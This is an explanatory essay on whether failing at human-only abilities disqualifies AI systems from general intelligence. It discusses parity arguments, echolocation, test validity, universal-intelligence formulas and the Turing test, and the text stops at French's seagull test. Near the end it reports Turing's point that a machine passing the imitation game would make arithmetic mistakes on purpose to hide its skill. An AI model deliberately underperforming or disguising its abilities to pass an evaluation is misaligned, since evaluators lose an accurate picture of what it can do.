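# Does failing at abilities only humans have disqualify an AI system from general intelligence?

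## What general intelligence means and what a failed test can show

General intelligence is competence across many domains and in new situations, rather than skill at one kind of task. Someone who can hold a conversation, plan a journey, follow a proof and cope with a burst pipe has it, but a chess program does not. An artificial system with general intelligence would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether any existing system is an AGI, and much of the disagreement concerns things that people can do and these systems cannot, such as moving a body or remembering what happened yesterday.

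The present round of the dispute began in February 2026 with a short Comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In it, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. LLMs learn from enormous quantities of text by predicting what comes next. In the University of California's account of the article, Erika Johnson quotes its lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." The condition matters because Chen and his co-authors compare the models with the standard that people already apply to one another, which is much lower than any ideal of intelligence.

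They begin with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then refine it to "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", with paradigm cases fixing what counts as sufficient. Feser (2026) reproduces this refined version in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* in order to attack it. Breadth is ability in several domains: mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within each domain. They offer no exact threshold and think any threshold would be arbitrary. People are clear cases of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator is a clear case of its absence, although it is better than anyone at arithmetic. Both examples are theirs, as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

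Johnson lists four things that, according to the article, general intelligence does not require. A system need not be perfect, since people are not. It need not master every field, since no individual does. It need not work like a human brain, and it need not surpass people, which would make it a superintelligence. The authors also do not require a body, autonomy or a sense of self.

Chen and colleagues propose three levels of evidence, in increasing difficulty, instead of one decisive test. The lowest is Turing-test level, which means basic literacy and adequate conversation. (In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation.) Expert level includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several domains, and competent practical and creative reasoning. Superhuman level means revolutionary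 scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the best current models have reached expert level, and they point out that few people would qualify as superhuman. Johnson adds that in a March 2025 Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

A system can do most of what these levels cover by exchanging text. A machine could reach expert level without ever lifting a cup or recalling a previous conversation, and many critics begin their objections with this point.

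### Three definitions in circulation

Daniel Story, in a comment under the Daily Nous post, calls the article's handling of its own definition "shifty". If AGI means doing almost everything cognitive that humans can do, then humans set the list, and motor control looks like one of the items. The article cannot then dismiss an item on that list as anthropocentric bias. This complaint is fair against the informal definition but has less force against the refined one, which uses people as examples of general intelligence and no longer treats their abilities as a checklist. However, the article moves quickly from the first definition to the second, even though that change decides whether a missing ability matters.

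Story's checklist comes from the most familiar definition of general intelligence, which compares machines with people. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The word "most" allows exceptions without specifying how many, and it is unclear whether making coffee counts as a cognitive task.

Another tradition defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, trace this definition to a 2007 paper by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, adopt a similar definition, adding that the agent must succeed by using information. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors conclude that current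 systems fall short because they remain brittle in situations that differ from their tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, starting from nearly the same definition, conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, so there is no threshold for a system to fall short of.

A third definition is based on learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher, distinguished success at particular tasks from adaptability and proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, holds a similar view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn better. Current models, which are trained on a large part of the internet, do badly by that measure. Chen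 and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess strength, but someone who defines intelligence as the speed of learning will answer that the comparison measures the wrong thing, and more chess results cannot settle that disagreement.

Feser, a philosopher in the scholastic tradition, rejects defining intelligence by a list of abilities. He argues that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, mathematics and science result from intelligence much as water's being clear and liquid results from its chemistry. He adds that immaturity or brain damage can block such abilities in a being that still has intelligence. On that account, a missing ability should not by itself disqualify a machine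 either. Feser's case against AI is a separate argument based on how the machines work.

The phrase "general intelligence" may not refer to a single thing. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post about the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On that view, the answer to the article's title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

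### Missing abilities and how they might count

Arguments about what machines cannot do tend to mix cases that need different treatment. Ordinary people have some abilities that a given AI system lacks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday scenes. Other abilities that the system lacks are rare or absent in people too. Most people cannot navigate by echolocation, and none can detect electrical fields in water. People can do still other things only with support. A person can live for eighty years with air, food and a good deal of help, but not at the bottom of the sea.

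The parity argument holds that a failure which does not count against people should not by itself count against a machine. It applies directly to echolocation, but it needs a further premise to cover dexterity, because people succeed at dexterous tasks.

When an AI system fails at something people can do, the failure may count against its general intelligence because the ability is part of what general intelligence means. In that case one failure is enough, however well the system does elsewhere. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Strict AGI therefore requires nearly every ordinary mental skill. Schneider distinguishes it from plain generality, the capacity to combine material from different domains and respond flexibly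 to new situations, which a system could have despite many gaps. Anyone who treats an ability as required needs to argue for the definition that requires it, and the fact that people have the ability is not enough to justify that definition.

A failure may instead be a symptom of a wider weakness. In people, a low score on one mental test gives some reason to expect low scores on others, because scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists call the shared part *g*, for general intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports a long dispute over whether *g* is a real cause or only a name for the correlation, but the inference works either way. The same correlations may not hold in machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the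 psychological literature on *g*, even though that literature defines the term.

Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, show how hard it can be to explain a failure. Researchers found that changes too slight for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had never learned the underlying concepts and had built a "Potemkin village" that works only on familiar data. Four years later, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed by experiment that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that are present in the pictures but that people cannot see. The errors fit both explanations, and it took further experiments to tell them apart. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who discuss this case, conclude that a bizarre failure on one task or a small range of tasks is no evidence against a system's general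 intelligence, just as optical illusions are no evidence against ours. "No evidence" seems a little strong. One odd error proves little, but repeated failures on otherwise different tasks that share one requirement would be a reason to suspect that the system cannot meet it.

The mildest possibility is that a failure only lowers a system's score. If general intelligence is partly breadth, a system that cannot do something is narrower to that extent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a model that sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights them and gives a system a score of 3.56. Somebody else could build an equally plausible model with different weights and get a very different number. So a critic can truthfully call an LLM narrower than a person because it lacks hands, but how much this lowers its score depends on the weights someone chooses.

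### What a test measures

Suppose a blind candidate hands back a printed history exam blank. The examiner wanted to measure knowledge of history, but the exam also required eyesight, which the candidate lacked.

Psychologists have three terms for what went wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and the printed paper has almost none for a candidate who can't see it. An auxiliary demand is something a test requires that it isn't meant to measure, which is eyesight in this case and might be the use of hands or a particular reply format in others. The third term is the distinction between performance and competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.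 The candidate scored zero but may know more history than anyone else in the room. Having someone read the questions aloud would remove the need for eyesight, and if the candidate still had no answers, the examiner would have learned something about the candidate's knowledge of history.

Suppose that 90% of sighted candidates who know no history would hand in an empty exam paper, compared with 5% of those who know history. An empty paper is then eighteen times as likely from a candidate who knows no history as from one who does, so it is strong evidence of ignorance. If the candidates are blind and the exam is printed, nearly all of them would hand in an empty paper whether or not they know history. The ratio is then close to one, and an empty paper is almost no evidence of ignorance.

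The same thing happens to language models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested models on analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar, using more and less demanding test methods. Models scored lower on the more demanding methods, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and less training data. A demanding test can therefore make a small model look less capable than it is. Hu and Frank took the idea from developmental psychology, where researchers have long argued over whether a young child who fails a task lacks the concept being tested or just can't cope with the task.

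Evaluators apply the distinction unevenly. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, psychologists who study people use it to question both good and bad scores, while those who study LLMs use it almost exclusively to explain away success. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) links this to what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. To be fair, researchers should either excuse some of the models' mistakes as they excuse people's, or test people under matched conditions and count their mistakes too.

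This leaves open which demands are auxiliary. Eyesight is incidental to a history exam but central to an eye test, and the examiner can tell the difference only because everyone agrees what history is. There is no such agreement about general intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI carries a judgment about which abilities are worth having. They also report disability advocates' complaint that standard intelligence tests ignore how disabled people perform in a broader social context. Whether a robot's clumsy hands are auxiliary, like the exam candidate's eyes, or part of what is being tested depends on the definition of general intelligence, which the two sides do not share.

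### Why a pass is not the reverse of a failure

When a capable system fails because of an auxiliary demand, testers can remove the demand and test again. But a system without the ability can also pass, and no change to the test is sure to expose it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave an extreme example in the comments on Daily Nous. His imagined table lists every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a suitable next reply beside each. A machine that only finds the right row and prints the reply would pass any test conducted by keyboard. Maudlin says nobody would call the machine intelligent, though the people who filled in the table were.

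Such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin grants this but thinks it is beside the point, because he is making the conceptual claim that good output does not amount to intelligence. He adds that background knowledge should affect how strongly output counts as evidence of intelligence. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit. On this view, it is not biased to credit a person with intelligence but not a machine that gives the same answers, given what is known about where each came from.

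The table refutes the idea that behaviour *defines* intelligence. It shows much less about what behaviour indicates in machines that exist, since none of them can hold a stored reply for every conversation. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be of manageable size, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates, as it does when people judge one another.

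In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to that comparison with people. Chen and colleagues treat human minds and LLMs as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs. Vannacci answers that only the human mind is a black box, because people built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-token prediction (a token is a word or piece of a word). Vannacci argues that this principle explains LLMs' behaviour without any appeal to understanding, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour the known mechanism cannot fully account for.

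This standard is too strict. If a complete account of the mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would rule it out in people, unless people are exempt because the concept was modelled on them. The training objective also specifies only what engineers rewarded, not what the network learned to compute to earn the reward. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". A contributor to the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to studies that trace the internal circuits models use to pick up new patterns from a prompt, and finds it strained to call the results mere interpolation between training examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats evidence about internal mechanisms as a complement to behavioural tests, which it considers insufficient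 alone because small changes to a task can make a successful model fail.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues give a more concrete example of similar answers from different processes. When people and LLMs were compared on rating the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. This difference is worrying, but it is still a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by looking at more than the final rating.

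The two objections from Maudlin and Vannacci concern how a machine produces its answers, so they would apply even to a machine that could do everything a person can do. Neither depends on whether the machine can make coffee, has a body or has memory.

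## Echolocation: a task most people cannot do

A bat flying in the dark makes short, high-pitched calls and uses the echoes to find obstacles and insects. The delay between call and echo gives the distance. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo that arrives 6 milliseconds after the call comes from something about a metre away. According to *Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain*, a study of bats in free flight, bats can distinguish distances less than a centimetre apart, which means detecting a difference in delay of about 60 millionths of a second.

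Some of the processing happens in the ear. When a mustached bat flies towards a stationary target, its movement raises the pitch of the echo, just as an approaching siren sounds higher. *Conjugating time and frequency* explains that the bat's ear is especially sensitive to the raised pitch and relatively insensitive to the pitch of the call, so the call doesn't drown out the echo.

Echolocation also requires a brain that can interpret what the ears pick up. Most objects have several reflecting surfaces, and their echoes often arrive too close together for the ear to separate. The echoes overlap and leave notches, which are frequencies where the combined sound is weak. Two surfaces 1.7 centimetres apart in depth return echoes about 100 microseconds apart, which puts the notches 10 kilohertz apart. Closer surfaces produce more widely spaced notches. *Jittered echo-delay resolution in bottlenose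 dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* describes a proposal that the brain converts this spacing back into distances. When several objects return echoes, the brain also has to keep them apart. Recordings in *First come, first served* showed that cortical neurons in one bat species respond mainly to the leading echo and suppress their response to the next. The bat also controls the timing of its calls, and *Active Listening for Spatial Orientation in a Complex Auditory Scene* cites evidence that this timing changes how its neurons respond to echoes.

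A person with a bat's ears would still lack this processing. Some people learn a coarser kind of echolocation, but most never do. Because echolocation takes a good deal of computation as well as hearing, most people's failure at it is partly cognitive. A critic of AI therefore can't excuse that failure just by saying that people lack the right ears.

### The parity argument

Nobody doubts a person's general intelligence because the person can't echolocate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this fact to question how people judge machines. Their examples of things people cannot do include communicating with dolphins by echolocation, dodging softballs while hovering in place, and calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They don't number their premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

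1. People fail at many tasks that require a system to use information well, and echolocation is one of them.
2. These failures do not show that people lack general intelligence.
3. An AI system's failure at something people can do shows that it lacks general intelligence only if there is a relevant difference between its failure and people's failures.
4. The fact that people find a task easy or important is not a relevant difference.
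5. Therefore, the mere fact that an AI system fails at something people can do does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

Most of the dispute concerns whether people's ease with a task is relevant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that treating it as relevant is anthropocentric, because the tasks and environments that people favour are a tiny part of those that an intelligent being could face. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard. Evolution gave people an uneven set of strengths. Children pick up language easily, but adults struggle with abstract logic, have very little working memory and quickly forget facts. A standard based on people measures what our species happens to do well and leaves out the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that blaming a language model for failing when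 its server is in the desert without power may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the sea.

They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, which gives people no special place. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and both words describe only how much a system resembles us. A strange intelligence may do better than any person at one task and then make a mistake on the next that no person would make. They treat general intelligence as a matter of degree because there is no correct way to weigh such strengths and weaknesses against one another.

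### Are people general at all?

One can also start from echolocation and reject the premise that people have general intelligence, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) do in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta. Goldfeder and colleagues say that researchers call people general because an educated adult can plan, move around, reason abstractly and make sense of a scene, and because people can train to become doctors, plumbers or mathematicians. They consider both reasons circular, because researchers define generality by what people can do and then find that people are general.

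Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, yet a modern program can beat him easily, and such a program is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Walking is easy for people but hard for machines, a reversal known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to evolution, which made people good at what they needed to survive and left them poor at much else.

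I think this example proves less than they need it to. Carlsen plays chess far better than a beginner, and a generalist doesn't have to be the best at anything. Fast Company (2025) reports that many researchers in AI and neuroscience give LeCun this reply and add that people are plainly generalists compared with a calculator.

Tasks that people cannot learn at all would be better evidence. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) gives several examples. Programs can recover passwords from the sound of typing, estimate a face from a recording of a voice, and predict from a picture of the back of the eye whether someone smokes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, believes that no person could learn to do these things unaided. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so he concludes that people are not general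 intelligences.

Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun says that a person would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. Nobody has tried this, but the prediction is reasonable. It suggests that human vision depends on assumptions built into the brain about how images are arranged, and that people would struggle in a world where those assumptions were false.

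Yampolskiy's definition is very demanding. The program that recovers passwords cannot estimate faces, so it isn't general either, and if two agents can each learn something the other can't, neither is general. He accepts that his definition makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence. His position is consistent, but he and someone who says that people have general intelligence may agree about every ability people have and differ only about whether to call those abilities general intelligence.

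The disagreement became public in December 2025, when LeCun told a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both sides. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation with enough time and memory. In principle, he argued, they can therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it more impressive that people had invented the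 game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have unlimited time, memory or attention. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Echolocation illustrates the difference between these positions. A person given a recording of a bat's call and its echo can measure the delay, multiply it by the speed of sound and halve the result to find the distance. With enough paper, they could also work out the spacing of the notches. So people can do the bat's computation in principle, as Hassabis says. But the bat has to finish before it reaches the wall, and a person working on paper would take far longer.

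The appeal to Turing machines also proves too much. An ordinary home computer with unlimited memory could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent before anyone installed a program on it. Being able to run the right program doesn't show that a system would ever find it by learning. Hassabis's point about invention is better evidence, because people did work out chess and aircraft for themselves in the time they had.

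The reply about a tiny fraction of possible problems has a similar weakness. Most mathematically possible problems have no pattern for any learner to find, and under the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. By that standard no system could be general, and people's shortcomings would not set them apart. François Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not an even sample of all possible problems. Judging how general a system is therefore requires deciding how much each kind of problem counts.

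The two men disagree more about the meaning of "general" than about machines. Fortune (2026) reported from the January World Economic Forum in Davos that both thought LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis considered the systems of the time "nowhere near" it.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to decide how much each problem counts without referring to people. They turned their informal definition of intelligence, achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

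Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), adding over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. It could be a person, a program or anything else that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins the coins. Rewards also tell the agent what its goal is, so the agent needs no language.
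- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, known as Kolmogorov complexity. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
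- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its rewards.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

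The formula gives low scores to specialists. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, would earn a large reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and very little reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter say that a simple program that tries actions and keeps a table of which ones earned rewards would score higher. They suggest that a person's score may also be "not that high" compared with those of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs. The formula would weight an environment full of echoes by the length of its description, whether or not people could cope with it.

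Nobody can calculate a score exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore present the formula as a definition and leave a practical test for later. Another objection, which *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. Favoring simplicity is also a weighting, and someone who thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to handle complexity could reasonably reject it.

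The most serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of programming language (strictly, on the reference machine that runs the programs). Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

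Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can severely distort scores. An agent that does nothing can earn almost the highest possible score if the language has a very short program for a world where doing nothing brings ordinary rewards and any other action brings zero reward for ever. That world then has most of the weight. The same method works for any agent that a computer could run. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score under the original formula. But with a language that heavily favours a world where AIXI's first move is disastrous, it scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

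Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one to measure intelligence. But they had no principled way to pick out a natural one, and they report that Markus Müller's serious attempt in 2010 failed. Legg and Hutter removed people from the definition, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

### Five tasks and two sets of weights

Choosing one reasonable set of weights over another can also reverse a ranking. The table compares a person with a hypothetical machine that is good with language and mathematics and has a sonar sensor and one clumsy arm. It gives invented scores from 0 to 1 for each on five tasks, with two ways of weighting them.

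| Task | Person | Machine | Equal weights | Everyday weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Proving theorems | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Translating between twenty languages | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Clearing a table | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Locating objects by echo | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **Weighted total: person** | | | **0.46** | **0.83** |
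| **Weighted total: machine** | | | **0.66** | **0.46** |

Each total is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights. With everyday weights, the person gets 0.36 for conversation, 0.015 for theorems, 0.005 for translation, 0.45 for clearing the table and nothing for echolocation, for a total of 0.83. The machine scores higher than the person with equal weights and lower with everyday ones, although the abilities of both are unchanged.

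Even with equal weights, the result depends on how someone divides up the tasks. Suppose the list had separate entries for lifting, carrying, stacking and wiping instead of one for clearing a table, and the person and the machine each scored the same on all four as they had on clearing the table. The person would win by 0.625 to 0.45 across the eight tasks. Someone who wanted a serious weakness to count for more than it does in an average could instead rate each system by its lowest score on any task. The person and the machine would then tie at 0.1, the person because of translation and echolocation, the machine because of clearing the table.

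However, some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. A chess program would score zero on all five tasks, so it would score lower than the person under any weighting. If chess were added to the list, with a score of 1 for the program and 0.2 for the person, the program would score higher overall only if chess had a large share of the total weight. That share would have to exceed a third if the other five tasks split the rest equally, or half if they kept their everyday proportions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this kind of comparison, saying that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The lack of a single correct weighting matters most when each system does well where the other does badly, as with people and current AI systems.

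### Many failures, important failures and shared causes

The parity argument shows that one failure is not enough to disqualify a machine, but critics of AI usually have longer lists.

A long list of failures can be strong evidence or hardly any, depending on whether the failures are independent. Suppose each of five failures would occur in 80% of brittle systems, meaning those that fail whenever a situation differs much from their training, but in only 20% of broadly competent ones. If the failures are independent, each multiplies the odds that the system is brittle rather than broadly competent by four, and all five multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. But if the system failed all five tasks only because it had no camera, the five failures are no stronger evidence than one.

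A shared cause of failures does not disqualify a system from general intelligence just because it lies in the mind rather than the equipment. LeCun attributes people's weakness at chess to their lack of memory for searching through many possible moves. Chollet gives the same explanation for their difficulty multiplying ten-digit numbers, and limited working memory presumably also stops them from calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. This one limitation causes failures in many different tasks, yet nobody takes it to show that people lack general intelligence.

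People also fail in ways that look brittle. Most can find a fairly short route through a set of points on a page. When researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, according to a study that Chollet cites and Yampolskiy repeats. A critic who saw a program do well on one version of a puzzle and badly on the other might say it had never understood the puzzle.

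I think people still qualify as generally intelligent despite such limits because they can usually find another way. Someone with a poor working memory can write things down, and someone who can't echolocate can switch on a torch. People even built sonar, which lets them find objects by echo without a bat's brain. Echolocation is therefore a slightly awkward example for Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve, since people often achieve the bat's goal of finding things in the dark by other means. By the same standard, if a machine can't do a task in the usual way but reaches the same goal by another route, its failure is only weak evidence about its general intelligence.

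A system that cannot find other routes is a different case. Suppose it fails in a strange building, at a new game and with an unfamiliar form, each time because it cannot adapt to a new situation. General intelligence includes competence in new situations, so these failures would count against the system by definition, and the parity argument would not excuse them. People's skill at such tasks would be irrelevant, because a bat or a dolphin that could not adapt to anything new would fail in the same way.

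A task's importance can mislead us in the same way. Clearing a table matters to people because they have tables, which is the kind of reason Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. But keeping track of objects that are out of sight matters for hunting, building, driving and almost any other activity in a physical world. A system that could not do this would fail at many goals, including some that no person has ever had. Echolocation has this kind of importance for many bats, but not for people, who can usually rely on sight.

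### "As general as people"

A simpler reply to the parity argument is that the "general" in AGI may always have meant "as general as people". If so, human tasks are special by definition and need no further justification. People's failure at echolocation then doesn't count against their generality, while a machine that can't hold a conversation or clear a table falls short of the human standard.

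Many definitions of general intelligence are based on what people can do, and the four described here don't include a test of echolocation. Goldfeder and colleagues quote a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that requires the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". Hassabis has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

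"Always" is an exaggeration. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, wrote that it is an abstract idea with no essential tie to human characteristics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him and report his explanation that researchers focus on human-level systems because they are a more concrete target. Legg, the other person who popularised the term, developed a formula with Hutter that also doesn't refer to human abilities.

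Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition restricted to human tasks contradicts itself by using the word "general". Chollet admits that generality measured against human cognition is "only 'general' in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues treat as a contradiction in terms. I don't find this persuasive, because a general store doesn't sell everything and a general practitioner doesn't perform heart surgery. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun complains that AGI is "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialised. That is a fair criticism of the name, but it doesn't show that it's wrong to ask whether a machine can do what people do.

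Goldfeder and colleagues make a better objection, that human abilities are a poor target for engineers. They want AI that learns useful tasks quickly, including tasks people can't do, and they see no reason why a system that predicts protein shapes should also fold laundry. But an employer wondering whether a machine could replace a worker has good reason to give human tasks most of the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept that too, since they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

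So the parity argument does not work against someone who openly defines AGI as matching people, because that definition includes a relevant difference between clearing a table and echolocating. But being "as general as people" doesn't mean being able to do everything people can do. No individual can do all of it, and many people cannot see, walk or use their hands. Unless the definition demands every human ability, a machine could lack some of them and still be as general as a person. Even a machine that fell short of the human standard might be able to pursue many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by general intelligence.

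## Questions that only a person could answer

Most people can't echolocate, so an intelligence test that required it would be unfair to them. A test can be unfair to machines in the same way if it includes questions that only a person could answer. Critics have made this complaint about the Turing test, and Turing raised a version of it when he proposed the test.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later versions of the Turing test leave out the part about men and women.

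Typed messages hide the players' bodies and voices, which Turing considered irrelevant to thinking. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. This early parity argument is narrower than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, because both of Turing's examples are physical, whereas echolocation is partly a mental skill.

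Typed tests also favor systems that learned from text. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) describe a long-standing preference for written answers in intelligence testing, especially in English-speaking countries, and say it has deeply affected how people view and pursue AI.

Turing also answered critics who said that a machine would never do certain things, such as be kind, fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for one purpose. He wrote that someone might build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that the attempt would be "idiotic". He thought this inability mattered only because it contributed to others, such as the difficulty of friendship between a person and a machine.

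However, the game is unfair even when the players' bodies are hidden. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man must hide its skill. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, he says that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose. A candidate can therefore fail the test by adding correctly, which is a problem for the test's construct validity as a measure of intelligence.

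Turing accepted that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the game well anyway. That is reasonable if passing is enough to show intelligence and failing shows nothing, but it leaves open whether a machine that loses because it thinks differently is intelligent.

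### The seagull test

The psychologist Robert French developed this objection forty years later. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that almost everything else that was intelligent would fail it.

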